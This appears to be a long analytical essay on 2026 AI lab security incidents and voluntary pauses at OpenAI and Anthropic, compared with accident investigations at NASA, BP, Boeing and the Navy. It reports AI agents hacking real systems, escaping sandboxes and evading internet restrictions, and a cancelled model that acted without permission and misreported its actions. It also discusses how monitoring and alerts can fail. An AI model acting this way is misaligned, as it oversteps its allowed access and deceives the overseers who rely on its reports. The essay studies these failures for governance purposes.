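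### Lapses at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Other labs have also struggled to keep intruders out and contain their models. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI information on behalf of China. In late October a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and gained access to Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records, which sounds much less serious. These cases resemble the complaints about widely shared information at OpenAI, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to keep an open research culture.

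Anthropic also disclosed in April that a version of its Mythos model used inside the company had gained unauthorised access. The company found out when the model emailed one of its researchers. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). DT Next also names Google and says that the companies did not know what their models were doing in these cases.

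Similar accidents at four companies make it less likely that OpenAI's culture alone was to blame. But they don't show that the problem was purely technical, because all four companies are racing each other and may all have skipped the same precautions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, blames "very bad security" and sloppy training at OpenAI in particular, but thinks the other companies are not much better.

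Incident counts don't show which lab is the most careful. OpenAI has searched the records of millions of past model runs for misbehaviour, and a company that looks harder will find more. If one lab found 80 of its 100 incidents and another found 30 of its 300, the first would look worse despite having a third as many. The law does little to correct this. According to Booth, California and New York require companies to report a safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. By that standard, OpenAI did not have to disclose the attack on Hugging Face.

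### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safety and knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state claims that this conduct broke California's Unfair Competition Law and was a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or many people.

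The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). In a statement, Bonta blamed an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. That is close to the low-status explanation, but it is one side's allegation, and no court has ruled on it. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified. OpenAI also said it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the incident.

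Bonta also described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that the number comes from OpenAI, which told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If most came before July, they would weaken OpenAI's claim to have been surprised. If OpenAI identified them only by searching old records afterwards, they would be better evidence of weak monitoring.

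The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as a single violation by both named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, or about five minutes of the company's revenue. A court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants court orders requiring the company to monitor its tests and secure its test environments. Such orders would help security staff more than a fine would, because an engineer who wanted to delay a test could say that the law required the delay.

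The lawsuit could also make the missing records public. Each side in a civil case can usually demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, which is how the public came to read Sutskever's account of the board crisis. California's lawyers could ask for the May team's messages, the on-call notes from 27 June and the full exchange between the executives and the two employees. If OpenAI settles first, the public may never see these records.

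## Cases in which companies slowed capability work for safety or security

Before the July break-in, OpenAI's executives had reportedly prioritized release dates over better monitoring. Afterwards, they paused some of the company's most advanced training. That pause and similar ones at Anthropic are the best evidence against the view that capability work always takes priority over safety and security. The strength of that evidence depends on who wanted the pauses and what the companies gave up by pausing.

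### What OpenAI stopped in July and August 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reports that the company first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. The company soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided project by project what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold.

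On 7 August, OpenAI concluded from its own tests that its unreleased Astra model might have Critical cyber abilities, and it halted work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It moved safety and alignment projects to the new, more secure environments first, so capability researchers had to wait.

| What OpenAI restricted | Trigger | When the restriction ended |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | The break-in | Project by project, starting soon afterwards |
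| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The break-in | After two weeks, on dates OpenAI has not given |
| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The break-in and Astra's abilities | Still on hold on 18 August, with no end date announced |
| Astra work that fell short of the new security rules | Signs of Critical cyber ability | Partly by 18 August; OpenAI released the model in early September |
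| Use of tools by advanced models without the new monitoring | The break-in, then Astra's abilities | Still in force when announced, with no end date |

Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, dates the launch of GPT-6 Astra to early September, so the halt to Astra delayed its release by about four weeks at most. In its safety report, OpenAI argued that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain.

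OpenAI says the new security rules brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the break-in probably used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing, or roughly one to three hours of OpenAI's revenue. The pause itself may have cost far more. It slowed OpenAI somewhat, but smaller training runs, other research and work on customers' products all continued, so the company kept its income.

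The monitoring could turn out to be the larger sacrifice. OpenAI requires it whenever Astra uses tools, and for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. The 20% overhead applies only to the compute used to run the monitored models. If running those models took a quarter of research compute, monitoring would take another 5%, equal to about 18 days of the lab's entire research compute over a year.

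### A second escape and a cancelled release

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training, which should have had no internet access, got around the restrictions and queried a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. That is much longer than OpenAI's 30-minute rule allows, but the rule covers only the highest-priority alerts, and this one may have ranked lower.

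OpenAI then stopped training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of the restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had been much less careful in July, when it restarted its cyber tests two days after taking a compromised server offline.

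During the September pause, news also emerged that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model planned for October. The company's safety staff had found that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was risky, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Customers would probably have wanted it, since it wrote better than its predecessor and was less likely to give up on hard tasks.

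OpenAI gave up less by canceling the model than it might appear. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, the company hoped to build later models from the same base model. It had also released two other new models the week before the cancellation. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents, and Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June. Releasing an agent that lies to customers would also have been bad for business. OpenAI hasn't said who made the final decision or whether any product managers objected.

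### Anthropic's pauses

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic first responded to OpenAI's slowdown in August by saying it did not need one itself. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training environments while it introduced real-time monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave security work to researchers who normally do pretraining, the first stage of training a model. Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria.

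Product staff lost something here. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, the delay let the company move more people to security and monitoring and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic has not said how many of those issues were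 serious.

Anthropic also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt from the wait, so Anthropic again decides what counts as capability work.

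Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* casts doubt on whether the delay was much of a sacrifice. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and the company alone decides when it is ready to start. Its prospectus had already disclosed the delay on 26 October as a risk to investors. Anthropic still released two sets of new models, on 22 September and 9 November, shortly before it listed its shares. But the article acknowledges that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

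Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise isn't evidence that investors liked the delay, though they evidently did not see it as a serious loss.

### How a six-week delay might buy three days

The AI Futures Project modelled how these measures would affect the pace of AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the forecasters think is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because other research and development continues, so researchers can spend the six weeks improving the methods they will use for the model they start in January.

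Getting a new model six weeks late can set a company's research back by only a few days. As a rough example, suppose the new model would make Anthropic's research 6% faster. Getting it 42 days late would then lose the company 6% of 42 days of research, or about two and a half days. The loss would be larger if the model sped up research more, or if the company also stopped its other research.

The 14-day wait could matter more because it applies to every new frontier model. If Anthropic kept this wait throughout a period of rapid automation, the project expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the white-collar milestone by three and a half to five months.

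Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly inadequate, and imagines only six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a far higher level. Six waits would total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the forecasters may both be right, because a company that releases a model six weeks late can lose customers to a competitor even if dangerous abilities arrive only three days later. In that case, Anthropic lost business and slowed capability progress only slightly, though it also gained time to fix its security.

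### Earlier delays and restricted releases

In February 2025, shortly before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, members of Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help someone make biological weapons. Competitors were preparing their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion, but he told staff to take the time they needed for tests. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg, the staff concluded after almost a week that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei described the decision as painful.

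In July 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of its open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download and run. Altman said the company needed to run more safety tests and could not recall the weights once they were out, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*. The Chinese company Moonshot released a competing open model the day he announced the delay. OpenAI released its own on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. It had already postponed the model once that summer, partly to improve its quality, so safety may not have been the only reason for the second delay.

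The longest voluntary restriction was on Anthropic's Mythos model. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had held it back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That would be a much larger loss than a week spent on tests, although the estimate is his own. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the US government also took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June. The company did not choose that interruption, so it is not evidence of staff influence.

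### When a pause shows that staff have influence

A pause that the chief executive wanted anyway shows that the company can be cautious, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if a security engineer disagreed with him.

| Case | Who is known to have raised the problem | Who decided | Had harm already occurred? | Other benefits to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Safety staff | Chief executive | No | A reputation for caution |
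| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Nobody named | Chief executive | No | Time to improve a model it could not recall |
| OpenAI's training pause, summer 2026 | Incident responders | Company leadership, apparently | Yes | Repairs to its systems and reputation |
| Halt to Astra work, August 2026 | Internal evaluators, apparently | Not disclosed | Not from Astra, as far as is known | Evidence of caution after the break-in |
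| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Safety staff | Not disclosed | Not from this model | Fewer lawsuits and angry customers |
| Anthropic's training delay, autumn 2026 | Nobody named | Chief executive announced it | None that prompted the delay, it says | Better protection for valuable model weights |

The delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the clearest case of safety staff influencing a release. They raised the problem before any known harm, and Amodei agreed to the delay even though he had strong reasons to release the model. But they needed only a week, and he could have refused. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra may be even better evidence, since OpenAI gave up a whole release, but outsiders would need to know whether anyone senior wanted to release the model.

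A pause after an accident is much weaker evidence that safety and security staff have influence than a delay before any harm. If nine labs in ten would stop training after an embarrassing break-in, even if their security staff had little influence, outsiders would learn almost nothing about the staff from the pause. But if executives agreed to a costly delay before any harm half the time at labs with influential safety staff, and a tenth of the time at other labs, such a delay would be fairly good evidence of influence, because it would be five times as likely at labs with influential staff.

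An accident can also change what capability researchers want. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face break-in had begun a broader change in how labs thought about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). If researchers who used to resist delays now favour them, safety staff may get more of what they ask for without gaining any power to overrule anyone.

A pause can be sincere even if it benefits the company commercially. Anthropic has good financial reasons to protect its model weights from theft, and the protection is still real. But restraint that also helps the company is poor evidence of what its executives would do if safety and revenue conflicted. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's worries about AI did not lead him to delay Anthropic's share sale.

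None of these cases shows safety or security staff keeping a major project stopped against the wishes of senior executives. The on-call staff who ended OpenAI's test runs in July came closest to exercising authority to stop work, but there is no sign that anyone above them disagreed. Executives may give way before a dispute gets that far, or staff may learn not to ask for delays they won't get.

### Rivals and antitrust law

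Executives who accept that a pause would reduce danger may still fear that a competitor will use the time to overtake them. Suppose two labs each receive a payoff of 5 if both slow down and 4 if neither does, because slowing down together makes an accident less likely. If only one slows down, it gets 2 and its rival gets 6. Each lab then does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and get 4 instead of 5.

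That fear limits restraint but doesn't rule it out. In August, Altman wrote that the whole field would need shared safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*. A company can pause briefly without falling behind when it has a lead or when its rivals are repairing their own systems. Anthropic's 14 days are less than a quarter of the shortest waiting period Amodei wants the law to impose. He would presumably find a longer wait easier if OpenAI had to observe it too.

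An agreement between labs would remove some of the fear, but it could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they produce. Safety is not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. A court could similarly object if labs agreed to delay their next models, since customers would have fewer products to choose from. An agreement on minimum standards for sandboxes would be easier to defend, because it need not limit what anyone sells.

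Companies can still slow down separately, even if each hopes the others will follow, but it is hard to prove that they decided separately. Amodei called for an industry slowdown on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. If all four companies had then delayed a model by six weeks, a court might have had to decide whether they had made a deal.

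Competitors may legally ask the government for a rule that binds them all, which helps explain why Anthropic wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing. A waiting period required by law would solve the antitrust problem and protect a cautious American lab from domestic rivals, but not from Chinese ones. Antitrust law doesn't prevent a single company from letting its own engineer stop a test for two days.

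## Accident investigations in spaceflight, oil refining and aviation

After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA officials told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that this did not reflect reality. Official reports on such accidents can show how people who wanted to stop an operation lost the argument.

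### Challenger and the burden of proof

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its seven crew members died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Rubber stiffens in the cold and seals more slowly. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, told NASA not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F.

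The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, reconstructed the call from testimony. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall centre, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation against launching. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that the shuttle might then have to wait until April. But Hardy also said he would not launch against the contractor's advice, which gave Thiokol something close to a veto. Its managers gave that up in a private half-hour discussion, during which one of them asked the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. According to Roger Boisjoly, who opposed the launch, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of it.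 Thiokol then recommended launching, and the commission concluded that it had done so at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

Lund explained that Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that its rockets were ready. That evening his colleagues were instead trying to prove that the seal would fail, and they couldn't. The side with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is weak in both directions.

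The engineers had better evidence than they realised. The argument during the call was partly about two flights with O-ring damage, launched at 53°F and 75°F, which made temperature look unimportant. The commission later compared all the earlier flights and found O-ring damage on all four launched at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 0.3%. The engineers had only an afternoon to prepare, and NASA's safety staff, whose job included looking for such trends, had not done the analysis.

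Nobody had invited the safety staff to the call either. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. According to the commission, one of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall and Kennedy, safety offices reported to the managers whose work they were supposed to check. Marshall's safety workforce shrank as flights became more frequent, apparently because NASA thought routine flights needed less checking.

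Nine missions in 1985 had already strained NASA's resources, yet the commission found that the agency planned 15 for 1986 and 24 a year by 1990. Some contract employees at Kennedy worked 72 hours a week or more, and astronauts had less and less time to train.

### How a fault comes to seem normal

Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers notice a part behaving in a way its design did not allow for. They analyse the problem, decide there is enough safety margin, and classify it as an acceptable risk. When the next flight succeeds, they treat that level of damage as normal, and only worse damage worries them. They can go through this cycle many times without anyone deciding to lower the standard.

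The O-rings followed this pattern closely. During the first nine shuttle flights, NASA found one damaged O-ring in the type of joint that later failed. From the tenth flight on, more than half of the flights had O-ring damage or escaping gas in those joints. For another type of joint, a review predicted that hot gas would erode at most 0.070 inches of an O-ring, but an O-ring on a 1985 flight lost 0.171 inches. Mulloy then placed a formal restriction on launches, but waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved launches did not know the restriction existed. One of NASA's precautions probably made the damage worse. Staff had doubled the pressure they used to check the joints for leaks, which could blow holes in the protective putty and give hot gas a path to the O-rings.

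A run of successful flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each flight had a one-in-25 chance of disaster, the shuttle would have had a 38% chance of completing its first 24 flights without one.

In Vaughan's account, managers mostly followed NASA's rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Each decision looked reasonable given the previous one. The commission gave more weight to the launch schedule and to Thiokol's relationship with its customer. The disagreement affects which remedies are likely to work. If managers sincerely believe that a fault is harmless, changing their bonuses will do little until someone investigates the fault again. But a crowded schedule is one reason nobody investigates, so both accounts can be right.

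### Columbia and the budget for safety

A piece of insulating foam fell from the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch in January 2003 and struck the left wing. The damage let in hot gas when the shuttle returned 16 days later, and all seven crew members died. Foam had been striking shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

Engineers assessing the strike asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but shuttle managers refused. The engineers then had to show without pictures that the wing was dangerously damaged. They used a computer model, but the piece that hit the wing was 400 times larger than the debris the model was designed for. The team managing the mission heard a three-minute version of their 40-minute briefing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board accused NASA of reversing the burden of proof, and Thiokol's engineers had felt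 NASA do the same 17 years earlier.

The board also found that the shuttle programme bought safety services from NASA's centres, so the people whose work needed checking decided how much checking to pay for. One official at the Johnson centre handled shuttle safety for the centre, the programme and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. Safety staff could not do their own detailed analyses. In meetings they could either approve what the programme wanted or try to persuade a committee in which the other side almost always had more information. Warwick quotes Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, objecting that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins."

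The Challenger commission had already recommended an independent safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office within weeks but left the centres in charge of their own safety staff. In 1990 government auditors criticised NASA for letting programmes fund their own overseers, but the arrangement continued. The shuttle budget lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, and managers outsourced some safety oversight to save money. A lab's new safety rules are therefore better evidence of its safety team's influence if they survive several years and a tight budget. OpenAI's rules were only months old in December 2026.

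### Texas City and the wrong safety measure

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed into an old vent system that released it into the open air, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. In its 2007 report, the US Chemical Safety Board blamed cost-cutting, production pressure and a failure to invest, and traced them to BP's senior executives. In 1999 BP had set a target of cutting the refinery's fixed costs by 25%, and it asked for another 25% cut in its 2005 budget, although much of the equipment was in poor repair.

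BP measured safety by how often workers got hurt, and their bonuses depended partly on that rate. Most injuries come from falls, cuts and similar accidents, which have little to do with whether a tower is about to overflow. If the yearly chance of an explosion doubled from 1% to 2%, the injury rate would look the same in 98 years out of 100. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that when an employer pays for the part of a job it can count, workers shift effort away from the rest.

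The refinery's managers also knew that three workers had died in accidents there in 2004, and that a survey in the weeks before the explosion had found an exceptional fear of catastrophe among the workforce. Ignorance among these local managers, who could not set their own budget, is therefore a poor explanation for the explosion. BP's experience at its Lima refinery had also shown that maintenance could pay for itself.

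*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, argues that developers make a similar mistake when they treat good benchmark scores as proof of safety. A benchmark can measure how often a model refuses to help with a crime, for example, but the result would be the same whether or not the sandbox had an open proxy.

### Boeing engineers who worked for the regulator

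Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had developed the aircraft in a hurry because Airbus was winning orders with the more efficient A320neo. Boeing also had a financial reason to keep pilot training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

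Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing defended the software by citing its record on a military tanker, although the version on the 737 MAX worked differently in ways pilots did not know about. Like NASA, Boeing argued from past success, but its success was with another product.

US law lets the aviation regulator delegate some certification work to the manufacturer's employees. These engineers represent the regulator, but Boeing pays them and controls their careers. A US House committee investigating the crashes obtained an internal survey that Boeing conducted in November 2016, while the aircraft was being certified. Of the authorised engineers who replied, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

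People in this position answered the survey's questions about pressure before anyone knew there would be a disaster, so hindsight could not have affected their answers. But the survey also covered Boeing's other aircraft, and engineers who feel pressure may still refuse to sign, so it can't show how many approvals the pressure changed. Frontier labs could run the same survey among their evaluators every year, but none appears to have published one.

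Delegation also has advantages. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than most government inspectors could, and the regulator could not easily have hired enough experts to replace them. AI companies make the same argument for assessing their own models.

### How the Navy separates safety from schedules

The Columbia board looked for organisations that handle dangerous technology well and chose two in the US Navy. The Navy started one of them, SUBSAFE, two months after the submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The programme is meant to keep water out of submarines and help them surface if it gets in.

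SUBSAFE divides power among three groups. A programme manager is responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule. A separate technical authority sets the safety requirements, and the manager cannot relax any of them without its approval. A third organisation checks that the work meets the requirements. The programme is also fairly well protected from budget cuts. After the Thresher accident, the Navy limited how deep each submarine could dive until it had been recertified, so a manager who was late with the safety work had a less useful submarine.

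In the case of the open proxy, this would mean that a technical authority for test environments had already banned any unapproved route to the internet. To stop the test, the security engineer would only have to report that the sandbox broke the rule, not persuade six people. If the evaluation lead wanted to continue, he would have to ask the authority for a waiver and explain why continuing was safe. The authority would have no responsibility for the release date, and the company's top management would fund it directly.

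The Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, Naval Reactors, works slightly differently in that the engineers who own the technical requirements are also responsible for safety, instead of leaving it to a separate department of inspectors. Its director serves for at least eight years, and so outlasts most deadlines. The programme keeps these engineers separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule, so safety staff can work within engineering and still be independent.

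The results look impressive, though they are hard to interpret:

| Programme | Record | Why the record may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE | One submarine lost since 1963, against 16 lost outside combat from 1915 to 1963 | Submarines also became better in other ways |
| Naval Reactors | No reactor accident in more than 5,500 reactor-years by 2003 | Serious accidents would be rare anyway |
| Aerospace Corporation, which checks US Air Force launches independently | 2.9% of launches failed, against 14.6% of commercial ones | Rockets and payloads may differ, and the numbers come from the industry |

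The Navy had earlier lost an average of one submarine every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 21 between 1963 and 2026, but it lost only one. Chance can't explain the improvement, though changes other than SUBSAFE might. The loss of USS Scorpion in 1968 is more informative. Kroll and colleagues note that the Navy had cut safety-critical work from Scorpion's overhaul to return it to service sooner. That is consistent with SUBSAFE working when the Navy follows it, although investigators have never agreed on why Scorpion sank.

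Naval Reactors' 5,500 reactor-years without an accident are still compatible with a true risk of about one in 1,800 per reactor per year. The record rules out a high accident rate but can't show how much the reporting lines contributed to safety.

### Peer review in nuclear power

Civil nuclear companies do have revenue to protect. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to inspect each plant about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other utilities. The institute grades each plant and reports the results to the other companies' chief executives and to the industry's insurer, which takes the grades into account when setting premiums. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, founded after Chernobyl, organises similar reviews in other countries.

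The institute can embarrass an executive in front of his peers, but it cannot close a plant. At Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where operators had been sleeping on duty, peer pressure worked only after the government regulator had acted. The institute had criticised the plant for years with little effect before the regulator shut it down in 1987. Early in 1988 the institute wrote to the utility's leaders that the company's management was at fault, and the two top executives soon left.

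Emergency shutdowns at US nuclear plants fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by the end of the century. The regulator was also becoming stricter, so the institute's work doesn't account for the whole decline. Reviews can also miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, which neither the regulator nor the industry's reviewers had caught.

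Like utilities, AI companies have a reason to review each other, because the public may blame all of them for one company's disaster. Kroll and colleagues argue that nuclear power, aviation and other industries changed when companies realised that their survival depended on safety, and that outside rules are necessary where safety conflicts with a company's interests. But frontier labs would find peer review harder than utilities did. Most US utilities had their own customers, so they lost little by showing a visitor how they ran a plant. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's sandboxes might learn how to train a better model.

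### Comparing the AI record

Some features recur across these investigations, and the AI evidence can be checked against each one.

| Feature | Found at | AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedules discourage precautions | NASA, Boeing | **Present** at OpenAI, if the reported emails are accurate |
| Doubters have to prove the danger | NASA | **Absent** for OpenAI's most severe alerts since the break-in; otherwise **unknown** |
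| Safety staff depend on managers they are meant to check | NASA, Boeing | **Present** at OpenAI; **unknown** elsewhere |
| Warnings do not reach decision-makers | NASA | **Present** at OpenAI before the break-in |
| Staff accept a recurring fault | NASA | **Unknown** |
| Bonuses reward a measure that misses the worst hazard | BP | **Unknown** |
| Managers cut spending on safety | NASA, BP | **Absent** overall, as far as is known |
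| The company assesses its own product | Boeing | **Present** at all the leading labs |

OpenAI appears often because reporters, investigators and courts have revealed more about it. All or none of the items on the list might apply to Google DeepMind.

The evidence for the third row is that research executives decided how much computing power Superalignment received, and that one executive has been in charge of both research and safety since July 2026. The seventh row is the clearest difference from NASA and BP, since the labs are growing fast and have recently moved engineers into security. But spending can rise and still lag behind the hazard, and OpenAI has closed several safety teams.

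The fifth row is the hardest to judge. An OpenAI employee told Booth, a reporter for TIME, that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and also said that nobody could patch everything a creative AI might do. The day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it revealed that it had shut down another internal model after that model escaped its sandbox. So the fault recurred, but Vaughan's pattern also requires people to decide that the fault is acceptable.

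A company can try to patch each escape and still come to treat escapes as normal. NASA changed its procedures after finding damaged O-rings, but kept flying without understanding why the damage happened. OpenAI would be repeating that pattern if it regularly restarted tests before it could explain the last escape. It did so in July, but one quick restart under time pressure is not yet a habit, and the company was more careful in September.

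Kroll and colleagues draw up a similar table but are less cautious, listing safety reviews without veto power as a typical feature of AI organisations. That description fits OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, but perhaps not Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. The table illustrates how old problems could appear in AI, but Kroll and colleagues did not survey companies to find out how common each one is.

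### Why the comparison has limits

After an accident, investigators know which warning turned out to be right. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA's list of hazards included 4,222 parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. Managers could not have investigated every item on that list as thoroughly as the accident board later investigated foam. The message board that OpenAI staff saw in May 2026 was likewise one report among an unknown number.

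Official accounts also influence one another. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, notes that journalists and academics relied on the Challenger commission's evidence and mostly reinforced its view that bad communication was to blame. The Columbia board consulted Vaughan, so its finding of normalisation is not an independent test of her theory.

Studying only disasters causes a further problem. Suppose nine in ten ambitious organisations work under deadline pressure, and accidents happen at random across all ambitious organisations. Investigators of four accidents would find pressure in all four about two-thirds of the time, even though it had caused none of them. Only studies that include organisations without accidents can show whether the pressure made a difference.

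Engineers also understood these older hazards better. The Navy can write requirements that a submarine either meets or fails because people know what water pressure does to a hull, but nobody can yet write such a requirement for a model's values. Regulators also had decades of experience with aircraft and reactors, whereas, according to Booth, no law governed the security of models used inside AI companies at the time of the Hugging Face attack. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit systems like those in nuclear plants, told Booth that big technology companies have a very different idea of what is safe. Nuclear plants, for example, often physically disconnect important systems from the internet.

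These differences weaken some parts of the comparison more than others. Engineers can test whether a sandbox, which is ordinary computing equipment, has a route to the internet. A technical authority modelled on SUBSAFE would suit that kind of hazard well, but it would have much less to enforce when evaluators suspect that a model is hiding its intentions.

### Copying a safety culture

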